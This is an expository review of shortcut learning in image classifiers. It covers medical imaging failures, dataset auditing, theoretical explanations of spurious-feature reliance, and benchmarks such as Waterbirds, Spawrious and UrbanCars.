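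Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall score therefore mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated, and hid poor performance on those who most needed a diagnosis.

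Comparing subgroups gives weaker evidence of a shortcut than editing an image, because some cases are simply harder. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that the hip fracture detector from Adelaide, which did equally well on matched patients, found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Pneumothoraces without a drain may also be smaller, and the researchers expected the labels for these cases to be less accurate. The drain probably explains part of the gap, but nobody in this study removed a drain from an image to measure how much.

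Testing at another hospital might not reveal that a detector relies on chest drains either. Zech and colleagues point out that such a detector could generalise well, because other hospitals use drains too, and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department. The problem still affects research with ChestX-ray14. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the dataset includes treated patients, and repeats its main test on a second dataset in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax.

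CheXpert, another large collection, has 224,316 chest X-rays of adults. Developers also use such collections to prepare networks for other tasks. For example, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CheXpert and then adapted it to detect pneumonia in children, for whom they had only 4,172 X-rays (*Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*).

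In dermatology images, ink marks can reflect a doctor's suspicion, because doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion before they cut it out and are more likely to cut out a lesion that worries them. Winkler, Fink and Toberer (2019), in *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested a network already approved as a medical device in Europe on images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. Ink marks led the network to label more of the harmless moles as melanoma, and heatmaps linked these errors to the blue ink.

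In a follow-up, Winkler, Sies and Fink superimposed scale bars, which doctors use to measure lesions, on skin images. Four of the bars reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, but the share of melanomas that the network recognised did not change significantly. The AUC fell from 0.953 without a bar to as low as 0.520. Since the lesions were unchanged, the bars must have caused the extra errors. The network may have learned from its training data that bars accompany melanomas, or the bars may have caused errors because they were unfamiliar. The errors were mostly false alarms, which fits the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

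### Auditing a dataset before training

In most of these cases, researchers found the shortcut after the classifier was trained, often because someone happened to notice a pattern. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool for finding candidate shortcuts earlier, developed by a team from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as the scanner or the patient's age, two scores.

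The first score is utility, which measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y. It is based on their mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The second score, detectability, measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The auditors train a network to predict A and compute MI(A; Â), where  is the network's predictions on new images. They adjust both scores for chance and for the number of possible values. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, because a classifier gains nothing from an attribute unrelated to the label and can't use one it can't detect.

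A disease can make an attribute seem more detectable than it is. If melanoma patients tend to be older, for example, a network could guess a patient's age by recognising the melanoma. When the disease affects how the image looks, G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate network for each label, using only images with that label, so that the diagnosis gives no clue to the attribute.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), whose public collections are often used as training data in dermatology. The task was to separate malignant from benign lesions. The 2019 collection has 25,331 training images.

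| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original image size stand out in the audit, even though the researchers had first resized all the images to the same dimensions. Both probably indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. Referral patterns can turn this information into a shortcut. If one clinic sends mostly suspected cancers, for instance, a classifier can use any trace of that clinic's camera as evidence of malignancy.

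To estimate how much seemingly small utilities of about 0.05 could affect a classifier, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, varied how well it predicted the label in training, and reversed the association in the test images. When the mark was as informative as the year or the image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was always visible and the association reversed completely.

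The audit identifies risks but can't show that a particular classifier uses an attribute. There is some evidence that the risks are real. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) compared an earlier version of the method with hundreds of trained models and found that it reliably flagged even nearly invisible artefacts that biased the models. A legitimate clue can also score high, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge the results.

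A more serious limit is that the tool can only assess attributes that someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have found the chest drains automatically. But it would have needed a label for drains, which the radiologist in the pneumothorax study added only after noticing the errors. The skin audit likewise didn't cover ink marks or scale bars.

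## Why does ordinary training learn shortcuts?

In blurred pictures, the background is the best clue available, so it is easy to explain why a classifier learns to use it. But in most photographs the animal alone determines the label, and the training data usually include a few exceptions to the usual background, such as cows on sand. This makes it harder to explain why training gives the background any weight.

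### A classifier that ignores the background

Let y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Each image is described by two numbers, c for the animal, which always equals y, and b for the background, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A linear classifier computes the score w_c c + w_b b and predicts "cow" if the score is positive. The margin is the score multiplied by y, and it is positive when the prediction is right.

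The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by w_c² + w_b², that give every training image a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual losses converges to the maximum-margin solution, given unlimited time.

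With images from all four groups, there are two constraints:

- Cows on grass and camels on sand: w_c + w_b ≥ 1
- Cows on sand and camels on grass: w_c − w_b ≥ 1

Adding the two constraints gives 2w_c ≥ 2, so w_c is at least 1 and w_c² + w_b² is at least 1. Only w_c = 1 and w_b = 0 reach that minimum, and they satisfy both constraints. The background therefore gets zero weight, however rare the exceptions are. Without any exceptions, only the first constraint would remain, the smallest weights would be w_c = w_b = ½, and a cow on sand would score zero.

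Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) start from this example in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* because real classifiers behave differently. They trained a maximum-margin classifier to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and added a binary input to represent the background. The more strongly this input correlated with the label in training, the lower the accuracy was when the correlation reversed.

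To find out why, they studied tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the core feature fully determines the label and has the same distribution in training and test data. The background is a separate input that takes two values in training and is independent of the core feature among images with the same label. They found two mechanisms that give weight to the background even under these conditions.

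### Geometric skew

In the example above, every animal is equally easy to recognise. Suppose instead that one cow on grass is half hidden, so c is only 0.2, while the animals on unusual backgrounds are all clearly visible. The sign of c still gives the right label for every image. The constraints are 0.2w_c + w_b ≥ 1 for the half-hidden cow and w_c − w_b ≥ 1 for the animals on unusual backgrounds.

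A classifier that uses only the animal needs w_c = 5, so its sum of squared weights is 25. The smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are w_c = 5/3 and w_b = 2/3, which reduce the sum to about 3.2. With these weights, the classifier uses the background for the hard image and keeps just enough weight on the animal for the exceptions. But an equally hidden cow on sand would score 0.2 × 5/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and the classifier would call it a camel.

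Majority groups are more likely to contain hard images because they are larger. Nagarajan and colleagues found that as the number of images grows, a model needs larger weights to separate images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes) by the core feature alone. They have no firm explanation but suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult cases.

Let r be the size of the core-feature weights needed for the minority images alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. If r is well below 1, the data have a geometric skew. For a background coded as ±1, the weight on the background in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies, roughly,

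1 − 2√r ≤ w_b ≤ 1/r − 1

For example, if r is 0.04, w_b is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers the margin of a majority image by at least 1.2, enough for the classifier to misclassify any such image whose margin was 1. As r approaches 1, the upper bound forces w_b towards zero. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, though Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the same reasoning explains some failures of neural networks.

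### Statistical skew

The second mechanism operates even in the original four-group example, because nobody trains for an unlimited time. Let p be the share of training images that follow the association, and let the loss on each image be e raised to minus its margin. If the weights start at zero and change continuously, the margins of the majority and minority images after time t are

m(t) = ln(1 + 2pt) and n(t) = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

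Since m = w_c + w_b and n = w_c − w_b, the weights follow directly. With p = 0.95:

| Training time t | Weight on the animal | Weight on the background | Background weight ÷ animal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

At first, all images have the same loss, so the majority images push up the background's weight because there are more of them. Later the losses are small, and so are the corrections. The ratio tends to zero, but training a thousand times longer only halves it. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in every easy task without geometric skew, the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

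The leftover weight on the background is not always harmful. In this example, the weight on the animal stays larger, so the classifier still gets all four groups right. It would make mistakes only if the animal were less clear, or the background signal stronger, than in training.

To test for this mechanism in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of each training image, one whose spurious attribute matched the label and one whose attribute did not. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new constraints, so the geometry stayed the same. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, networks trained on the unbalanced data still relied more on the spurious attribute than networks trained on the balanced data.

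### Simplicity bias

Both of these mechanisms can operate even when the core feature is as simple as the background. Another explanation is that networks prefer to learn simple features over complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour works for everything except polar bears, while shape is more reliable but requires a more complicated rule. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows.

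In one experiment, each image showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these images perfectly. Shuffling the vehicles between test images didn't change the networks' answers, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

The digits matched the label in every training image, so training did not penalise a classifier for ignoring the vehicles. In a second, more informative experiment, Shah and colleagues used artificial data with a simple feature that could predict only 95% of labels and several complex features that could each predict all of them. Small networks still relied on the simple feature alone and got about 95% of new cases right. After the researchers removed that feature, the same networks reached 100%.

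The accompanying theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, trained for a fixed number of steps from small random weights, on data with one simple feature and one slightly more complex feature, each of which fully predicts the label.

This result partly conflicts with the maximum-margin account. These networks would have had a larger margin if they had used all the features, so they relied on a shortcut because training did not maximise the margin. Under geometric skew, reliance on the shortcut instead results from maximising it. Both can happen in different settings, but margin maximisation can't be the general explanation for how networks choose features.

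It is also uncertain how far simplicity bias explains failures on photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because there was no general definition of a feature. The idea that spurious attributes are usually the simpler ones is a hypothesis, though it is plausible for backgrounds and scanner traces.

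Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, propose a measure of simplicity that works on ordinary pixels. A background is simple if a few patterns, such as an even blue, account for most of its variation. When they processed the backgrounds of CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks to spread the variation over more patterns, a linear model relied less on the backgrounds.

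### Which feature does a network learn first?

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (June 2026), LaBonte and Muthukumar prove a connection between simplicity and the course of training. They analyse a network with two layers of weights. The label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input alone gives any information about it. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label except in a fraction λ of cases.

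Early in training, the network's weights on both features grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the network classifies the majority confidently, the loss on those cases nearly vanishes, leaving little gradient to learn the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with enough training to learn the core feature if there were no shortcut. The full proof requires minority cases to be extremely rare, with λ shrinking towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

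In simulations where exceptions were more common, the network learned the core feature later. It also kept the shortcut, mostly in separate neurons, which fits other evidence that ordinarily trained networks still encode the core feature. In a simplified model of one neuron, the core feature initially grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is 0.28 when 5% of cases are exceptions, but only 0.05 when 0.5% are. A network can therefore learn from rare exceptions, but it may take much longer to do so.

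*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that a network trained on *Coloured MNIST*, where a digit's colour correlates with its label, learns colour quickly, and that shape becomes dominant only later. Randomness in the data can keep colour dominant for longer.

Photographs also show signs of this. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored training examples by how hard they were for a network to learn. One score based on the network's error and another based on its uncertainty each identified minority examples better than chance in all five datasets. The number of times the network learned an image and then forgot it also did so on Waterbirds. These results show that minority images tend to be hard to learn, but not which mechanism makes them hard.

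### Do larger models do worse on minority groups?

A large enough network can fit every training image, including the exceptions, without learning a rule that works for new exceptions. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested whether increasing model size makes this problem worse. For the hair-colour task on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, they trained a ResNet-10 at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they took features from a fixed, pretrained network, randomly recombined them into 1 to 10,000 new features, and trained a linear classifier on these new features.

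The main experiments used reweighting, which divides each image's loss by its group's share of the training data so that all groups count equally. The experiments were also repeated with ordinary training. The table gives the error on the worst group.

| Dataset and training | Best small model | Models large enough to fit all training images |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, reweighted | 25.6% | Over 60% at the largest sizes |
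| Waterbirds, reweighted | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| CelebA, ordinary | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Waterbirds, ordinary | About 44% | About 44% |

Larger models had a lower average error in every case. But increasing model size clearly worsened performance on minority groups only under reweighting, because ordinary training already did badly on those groups at every size. A small model can't fit all the images, so giving minority images extra weight forces it to find a rule that works for them. A large model can satisfy the reweighted objective by memorising the minority images instead.

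Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours solutions that memorise as few images as possible. They make this precise for a linear classifier with many extra inputs of pure noise, which it can use to memorise individual images. Let n be the number of training images, n_min the number in minority groups, and σ² the size of the noise inputs. The sums of squared weights then satisfy

- with the spurious attribute but not the core feature: at most A + B n_min/σ²
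- with the core feature but not the spurious attribute: at least C n/σ²

where A, B and C are positive constants. A classifier that uses the spurious attribute has to memorise only the exceptions. One that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise some images from every group. When exceptions are rare, the spurious attribute is cheaper.

The theorem assumes that the core feature is noisy, the spurious attribute is nearly noise-free, and at most one image in 2,001 has a spurious attribute that doesn't match its label. With enough noise inputs, the worst-group error is then at least two thirds. The error can be below a quarter if there are no noise inputs and the model is trained with reweighting on plenty of data. In simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority group was large enough and the spurious attribute informative enough. When the groups were balanced,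 larger models did better.

Sagawa and colleagues' argument resembles Nagarajan and colleagues' account of geometric skew, since in both cases the shortcut allows smaller weights. The core feature needs larger weights in the first account because it is noisy, and in the second because it is harder to use on some images, even though it is fully predictive. Real datasets could easily have both problems. Reweighting can't remove either one in a large linear model trained indefinitely, because every image still imposes the same margin constraint, whatever its weight in the loss.

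Later evidence on model size is more encouraging for ordinary training. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several kinds of network and found no case where larger networks did worse on the worst group. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size, so the gain probably depends on what larger networks learn in pretraining. On CelebA, size made little difference.

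### Longer training, weight penalties and more data

The explanations differ most clearly in what they imply about longer training. Longer training gradually reduces the effect of statistical skew, and it can give a network time to learn a complex core feature if exceptions to the shortcut are common enough. It does not remove the effect of geometric skew, which remains in the maximum-margin solution.

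The effect of penalising large weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, depends on the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty improved the worst-group accuracy of large reweighted models, apparently by preventing them from memorising minority examples, but that worst-group accuracy stayed low under ordinary training. For ordinary linear regression, Bombari and Mondelli prove that a penalty can create reliance on a spurious feature. With no penalty and enough data, the expected reliance is zero. But the penalty that gives the lowest loss on in-distribution data lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on ordinary validation data will therefore tend to choose a model that uses the spurious feature.

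This proof assumes normally distributed data, a label that depends linearly on the core feature plus noise, and many more images than input dimensions. Bombari and Mondelli also show that a much larger model built on random features behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even when the developer sets none. This may help explain why the large networks in their experiments relied on spurious features without an explicit penalty.

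More data of the same kind may not help either. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too, but Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse this relationship. Larger datasets did not correct the reversal and sometimes made it worse.

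## How do benchmarks measure reliance on shortcuts?

To find out whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, researchers need test images that break the association between the shortcut and the label, and a random test split rarely contains enough of them. A benchmark for shortcut reliance consists of a fixed set of training images with a known association, a test set that shows whether a classifier relies on it, and an agreed way of scoring. Researchers can train different classifiers on the same images and compare the results.

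### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, the most widely used of these benchmarks, by cutting birds out of photographs from one collection, CUB, and pasting them onto scenes from another, Places. CUB provides the species and exact outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo or broadleaf forests.

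In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of each group. The accuracies in the last column of this table are invented, to show how the scoring works.

| Group | Training images | Share of training images | Test images | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 80% |
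| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 95% |

In the test set, half of each kind of bird is on land and half on water, so the background gives no information about the bird. This also makes accuracy on minority groups easier to measure. With the training proportions, the test set would have only about 64 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The actual test set has 642, which reduces the standard error to about 2 points.

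The drawback is that the ordinary average over the test images no longer estimates accuracy on data like the training data. The classifier in the table gets 86.8% of the test images right, but minority groups make up half of those images and only 5% of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training images:

0.730 × 99% + 0.038 × 80% + 0.012 × 60% + 0.220 × 95% = 96.9%

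The worst-group accuracy is simply the lowest of the four, 60%.

The validation set has the same balance as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues chose this balance so they could compare training methods with stable hyperparameters. They warn that tuning for worst-group accuracy would be harder in practice, where validation data are usually skewed.

### Faces, digits, pets and wildlife

The CelebA hair-colour task uses unaltered photographs, and only one of its four groups is rare. The 162,770 training images include 22,880 blond women but just 1,387 blond men. The rest are split fairly evenly between 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond. Since most of the women are not blond, being a woman is weak evidence of blond hair. But only 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier can gain accuracy by treating a man's face as evidence against blond hair.

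The test set has only 180 photographs of blond men because Sagawa and colleagues could not produce more. An accuracy of 41% on so few images has a standard error of 3.7 points, so small differences between methods on this group could easily be due to chance.

In Coloured MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues made the spurious attribute more predictive than the core feature in training. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another, but only 10% of the time in the test set.

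A network trained with ERM had 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, while one trained on grey digits had 73.0% on the test data. Using colour is the best strategy on data like the training data, unlike in Waterbirds, where the bird alone determines the label. The only sign in the training data that colour might be unreliable is that its association with the label differs between the two training sets.

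*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorts the photographs of each class in Visual Genome by context, such as cats with a sink or dogs with a surfboard, using annotators' lists of the objects in each photograph. This gives 12,868 sets of images from 410 classes. In the best-known task, the training images mostly show cats indoors and dogs outdoors. Liang and Zou varied the share of indoor dogs and outdoor cats while keeping the training set at 1,700 images. On a balanced test set, the worst-group accuracy of ERM was 71.5% when that share was 12%, 70.1% at 6%, and 56.2% at 1%.

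One benchmark uses how often two contexts appear in the same photographs to estimate how different the contexts are. In one test, every test image showed a dog with a shelf, and the training cats were on sofas and beds. When the training dogs were with cabinets and beds, a classifier recognised 84.4% of the test dogs. When the training dogs were with boats and surfboards, a second classifier recognised only 24.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The second classifier had probably learned to label animals in indoor scenes as cats.

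*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) is a larger benchmark of about 232,000 images, each approved by two annotators. The images were chosen from more than a million found by searching the web for phrases such as "dog sitting on grass". They show 80 kinds of object in ten shared contexts, such as water or dim light, and in ten further contexts specific to each kind. A ResNet-50 trained with ERM reached 77.5% accuracy on contexts missing from its training data, compared with 85.6% for one trained on images from those contexts.

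Yang and colleagues adapted part of NICO++ to test attribute generalisation, with 60 kinds of object and six contexts. They excluded a combination of object and context from the training data if it had fewer than 75 images, so some objects appear in certain contexts only in validation and testing. Recent work, such as *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), still includes Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and NICO++ in its tests.

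WILDS is a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that arise in practice. Camelyon17 has microscope images of tissue from different hospitals, and iWildCam has camera-trap pictures from different locations. The test images come from hospitals or camera locations that are not in the training data. Liang and Zou object that such datasets lack systematic annotation of what differs between the sources. Zhang and colleagues add that experimenters can't control the strength of the shift in iWildCam. A loss of accuracy on these datasets therefore reflects a realistic shift but is hard to attribute to a particular shortcut.

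### How the designs differ

| Benchmark | Group labels | Minority groups in training | Association in the test data | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Yes | Yes, 5% of each class | Disappears | Composed |
| CelebA hair colour | Yes | Yes, mainly blond men | Remains | Natural |
| Coloured MNIST | Yes | Yes, 10% to 20% | Reverses | Artificially coloured |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | Yes | Yes, 1% to 12% | Disappears | Natural |
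| NICO++, as adapted by Yang and colleagues | Yes | Some combinations are missing | Almost disappears | Natural |
| Camelyon17 and iWildCam | Hospital or camera only | Test hospitals and cameras are missing | Not controlled | Natural |

Minority groups in the training data give a learning algorithm some evidence against the shortcut. *AIM* (2025) also uses a version of Waterbirds with no minority groups, in which every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. A classifier can then learn to rely on the bird rather than the background only if something else leads it to do so, such as pretraining or an assumption built into the method.

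Scores on different benchmarks are not directly comparable, because the association between shortcut and label in the test set varies. A classifier that uses only the background gets 50% on Waterbirds test images, but one that uses only colour gets 10% on Coloured MNIST. When the test set reverses the training association, a classifier can also score well by using the wrong rule. In Coloured MNIST, a classifier that always chose the opposite of the label suggested by the colour would get 90% in the test, more than the 75% possible from the shape of the digit. The same strategy would gain nothing on a balanced test set, where the shortcut does not predict the label.

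In CelebA, the association between hair color and gender remains in the test data, so only the group accuracies can reveal a classifier's reliance on it. These accuracies are harder to interpret than those in Waterbirds because blond men may differ from blond women in ways other than gender, such as hair length, that could make them harder to classify. Composite images avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which bird goes on which background. They look less realistic, but the pasting can't explain the gap between groups in Waterbirds, since all the training and test images are composites.

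Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the attribute predicts the label in the training data, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It is 0.87 for Waterbirds, 0.41 for MetaShift, 0.31 for CelebA and 0.20 for NICO++. A weaker association does not guarantee a smaller failure, since Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary classifier had lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA than on Waterbirds. An overall measure of association can be low even when one group is very rare.

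### Spawrious: generated dogs

By 2023, the best methods had passed 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which left little room for improvement. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) therefore built a harder benchmark, *Spawrious*, with 152,064 generated images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They wrote prompts for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, that specified the breed, background, fur, pose and time of day. They then used a second program to caption the images and discarded those whose captions lacked important words such as "dog".

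Spawrious has two kinds of task, each with easy, medium and hard versions. In a one-to-one task, each breed has its own usual background, and all breeds share one other background. In a many-to-many task, a pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. The table shows the hard version of both kinds.

| Breed | One-to-one: training | One-to-one: test | Many-to-many: training | Many-to-many: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
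| Bulldog | Mostly jungle, some beach | Mountain | Beach or snow | Desert or mountain |
| Dachshund | Mostly mountain, some beach | Snow | Beach or snow | Desert or mountain |
| Labrador | Mostly snow, some beach | Desert | Desert or mountain | Beach or snow |
| Corgi | Mostly desert, some beach | Jungle | Desert or mountain | Beach or snow |

As in Coloured MNIST, the one-to-one training data come in two sets that differ in how strongly breed is associated with background. In one set, 97% of dogs are on their breed's usual background, compared with 87% in the other. In the test set, every dog is on a background that was typical of another breed in training, so a classifier that used only the background would get every image wrong.

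In the many-to-many task, the background narrows the choice to two breeds but can't distinguish between them. A classifier could use the background to choose the pair and the dog's appearance to choose within it. It would then classify every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly, because the pairs of backgrounds are swapped in the test set.

All the methods that Lynch and colleagues tested scored 98% to 99% on new images like the training data. The table gives the accuracy on the shifted test data of a ResNet-50 trained with ERM. Random guessing would score 25%.

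| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

The background seems to have caused the errors. In the hard one-to-one task, the most common mistake was labeling dachshunds as labradors. The test dachshunds were in snow, the usual background for labradors in training. Each breed had the same number of images, so class imbalance can't explain the errors.

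Lynch and colleagues consider many-to-many associations more challenging than one-to-one associations, and none of their six training methods reached 70% on the medium or hard many-to-many task with a ResNet-50. But only the one-to-one training data contain exceptions, the dogs on the shared background, and this could account for much of the difference in difficulty. ERM also did better on the easy many-to-many task than on any of the one-to-one tasks, so the particular combinations of breeds and backgrounds matter too.

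Lynch and colleagues chose the combinations for each difficulty level by how well an ordinary classifier did on them, with no theoretical basis for the levels. The ResNet-50 then did worse on the medium many-to-many task than on the hard one. Choosing tasks because ERM fails on them may also make other methods look better by comparison.

### Several shortcuts at once

Each of these benchmarks designates one spurious attribute, but a real image can contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov et al., 2023) introduced UrbanCars to test classifiers on images with two. Each image shows a car in the centre and another object on the right, against a background. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. The two spurious attributes are the background, which is urban (alleys, crosswalks) or rural (forest roads, field roads),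 and the other object, which is also urban (fire hydrants, stop signs) or rural (cows, horses).

In the training set, the background matches the car in 95% of images, and the object independently matches the car in 95%. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images (0.95 × 0.95), only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of all eight combinations of car, background and object.

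Worst-group accuracy is a poor measure here because it mainly reflects images in which neither the background nor the object matches the car. Li and colleagues instead report how far accuracy falls when the background, the object or both are unusual for the car. The table converts their results into accuracies. Group DRO is a training method that gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, and subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size.

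| Method and labels used in training | Like the training data | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no labels | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Subsampling, background labels | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
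| Subsampling, object labels | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Subsampling, both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

The model trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) relied on both shortcuts. Its accuracy fell by 11 to 15 points when one clue was misleading and by 69 points when both were, which left it well below the 50% expected from guessing. When only one clue was misleading, the other clue and the car itself were usually enough for the model to answer correctly.

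Training with labels for only one attribute made models rely less on that attribute and more on the other. For instance, subsampling with object labels raised accuracy on unusual objects from 86.4% to 95.6% but lowered accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 82.3% to 32.9%, probably because the background is the easiest clue left once the object no longer predicts the label.

Worst-group accuracy could hide this trade-off. Group DRO with background labels raised accuracy from 28.4% to 39.5% when both clues were unusual, which would look like an improvement, but it lowered accuracy on unusual objects by 17 points. The size of the drop can also be misleading. With both labels, subsampling lost only 6 points when both clues were unusual, compared with 16 for group DRO, but it was less accurate in every column. Subsampling cuts all eight groups to the size of the smallest, which leaves only about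 1% of the training images.

Some methods do without group labels by inferring the groups from the errors of a briefly trained network. On UrbanCars, the result depended on when that training stopped. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After a second pass, they matched each in about 71%. EIIL, one such method, lost 4 points on unusual backgrounds and 25 on unusual objects when it used the network from the first pass, but 22 and 7 points, respectively, when it used the network from the second.

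Li and colleagues also looked for multiple shortcuts in ImageNet. Many training images in the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. The researchers made a test set called ImageNet-W by adding a similar transparent watermark to every validation image. The watermark reduced a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% and raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Across the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7 points.

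The rise for cartons is the clearer evidence of a shortcut. The ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" increased by only 7.6 points, while overall accuracy fell by 26.7 points, so many of the new errors must have had another cause. The watermark may have covered part of the object, for example.

The evidence that suppressing one shortcut strengthens another is much weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. When Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, the loss of accuracy on unusual textures shrank from 69.4 to 64.0 points. But the accuracy gain on watermarked cartons grew from 30 to 36 points, and the background gap on ImageNet-9 grew from 5.2 to 5.7. The six-point change on cartons amounts to three images, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class.

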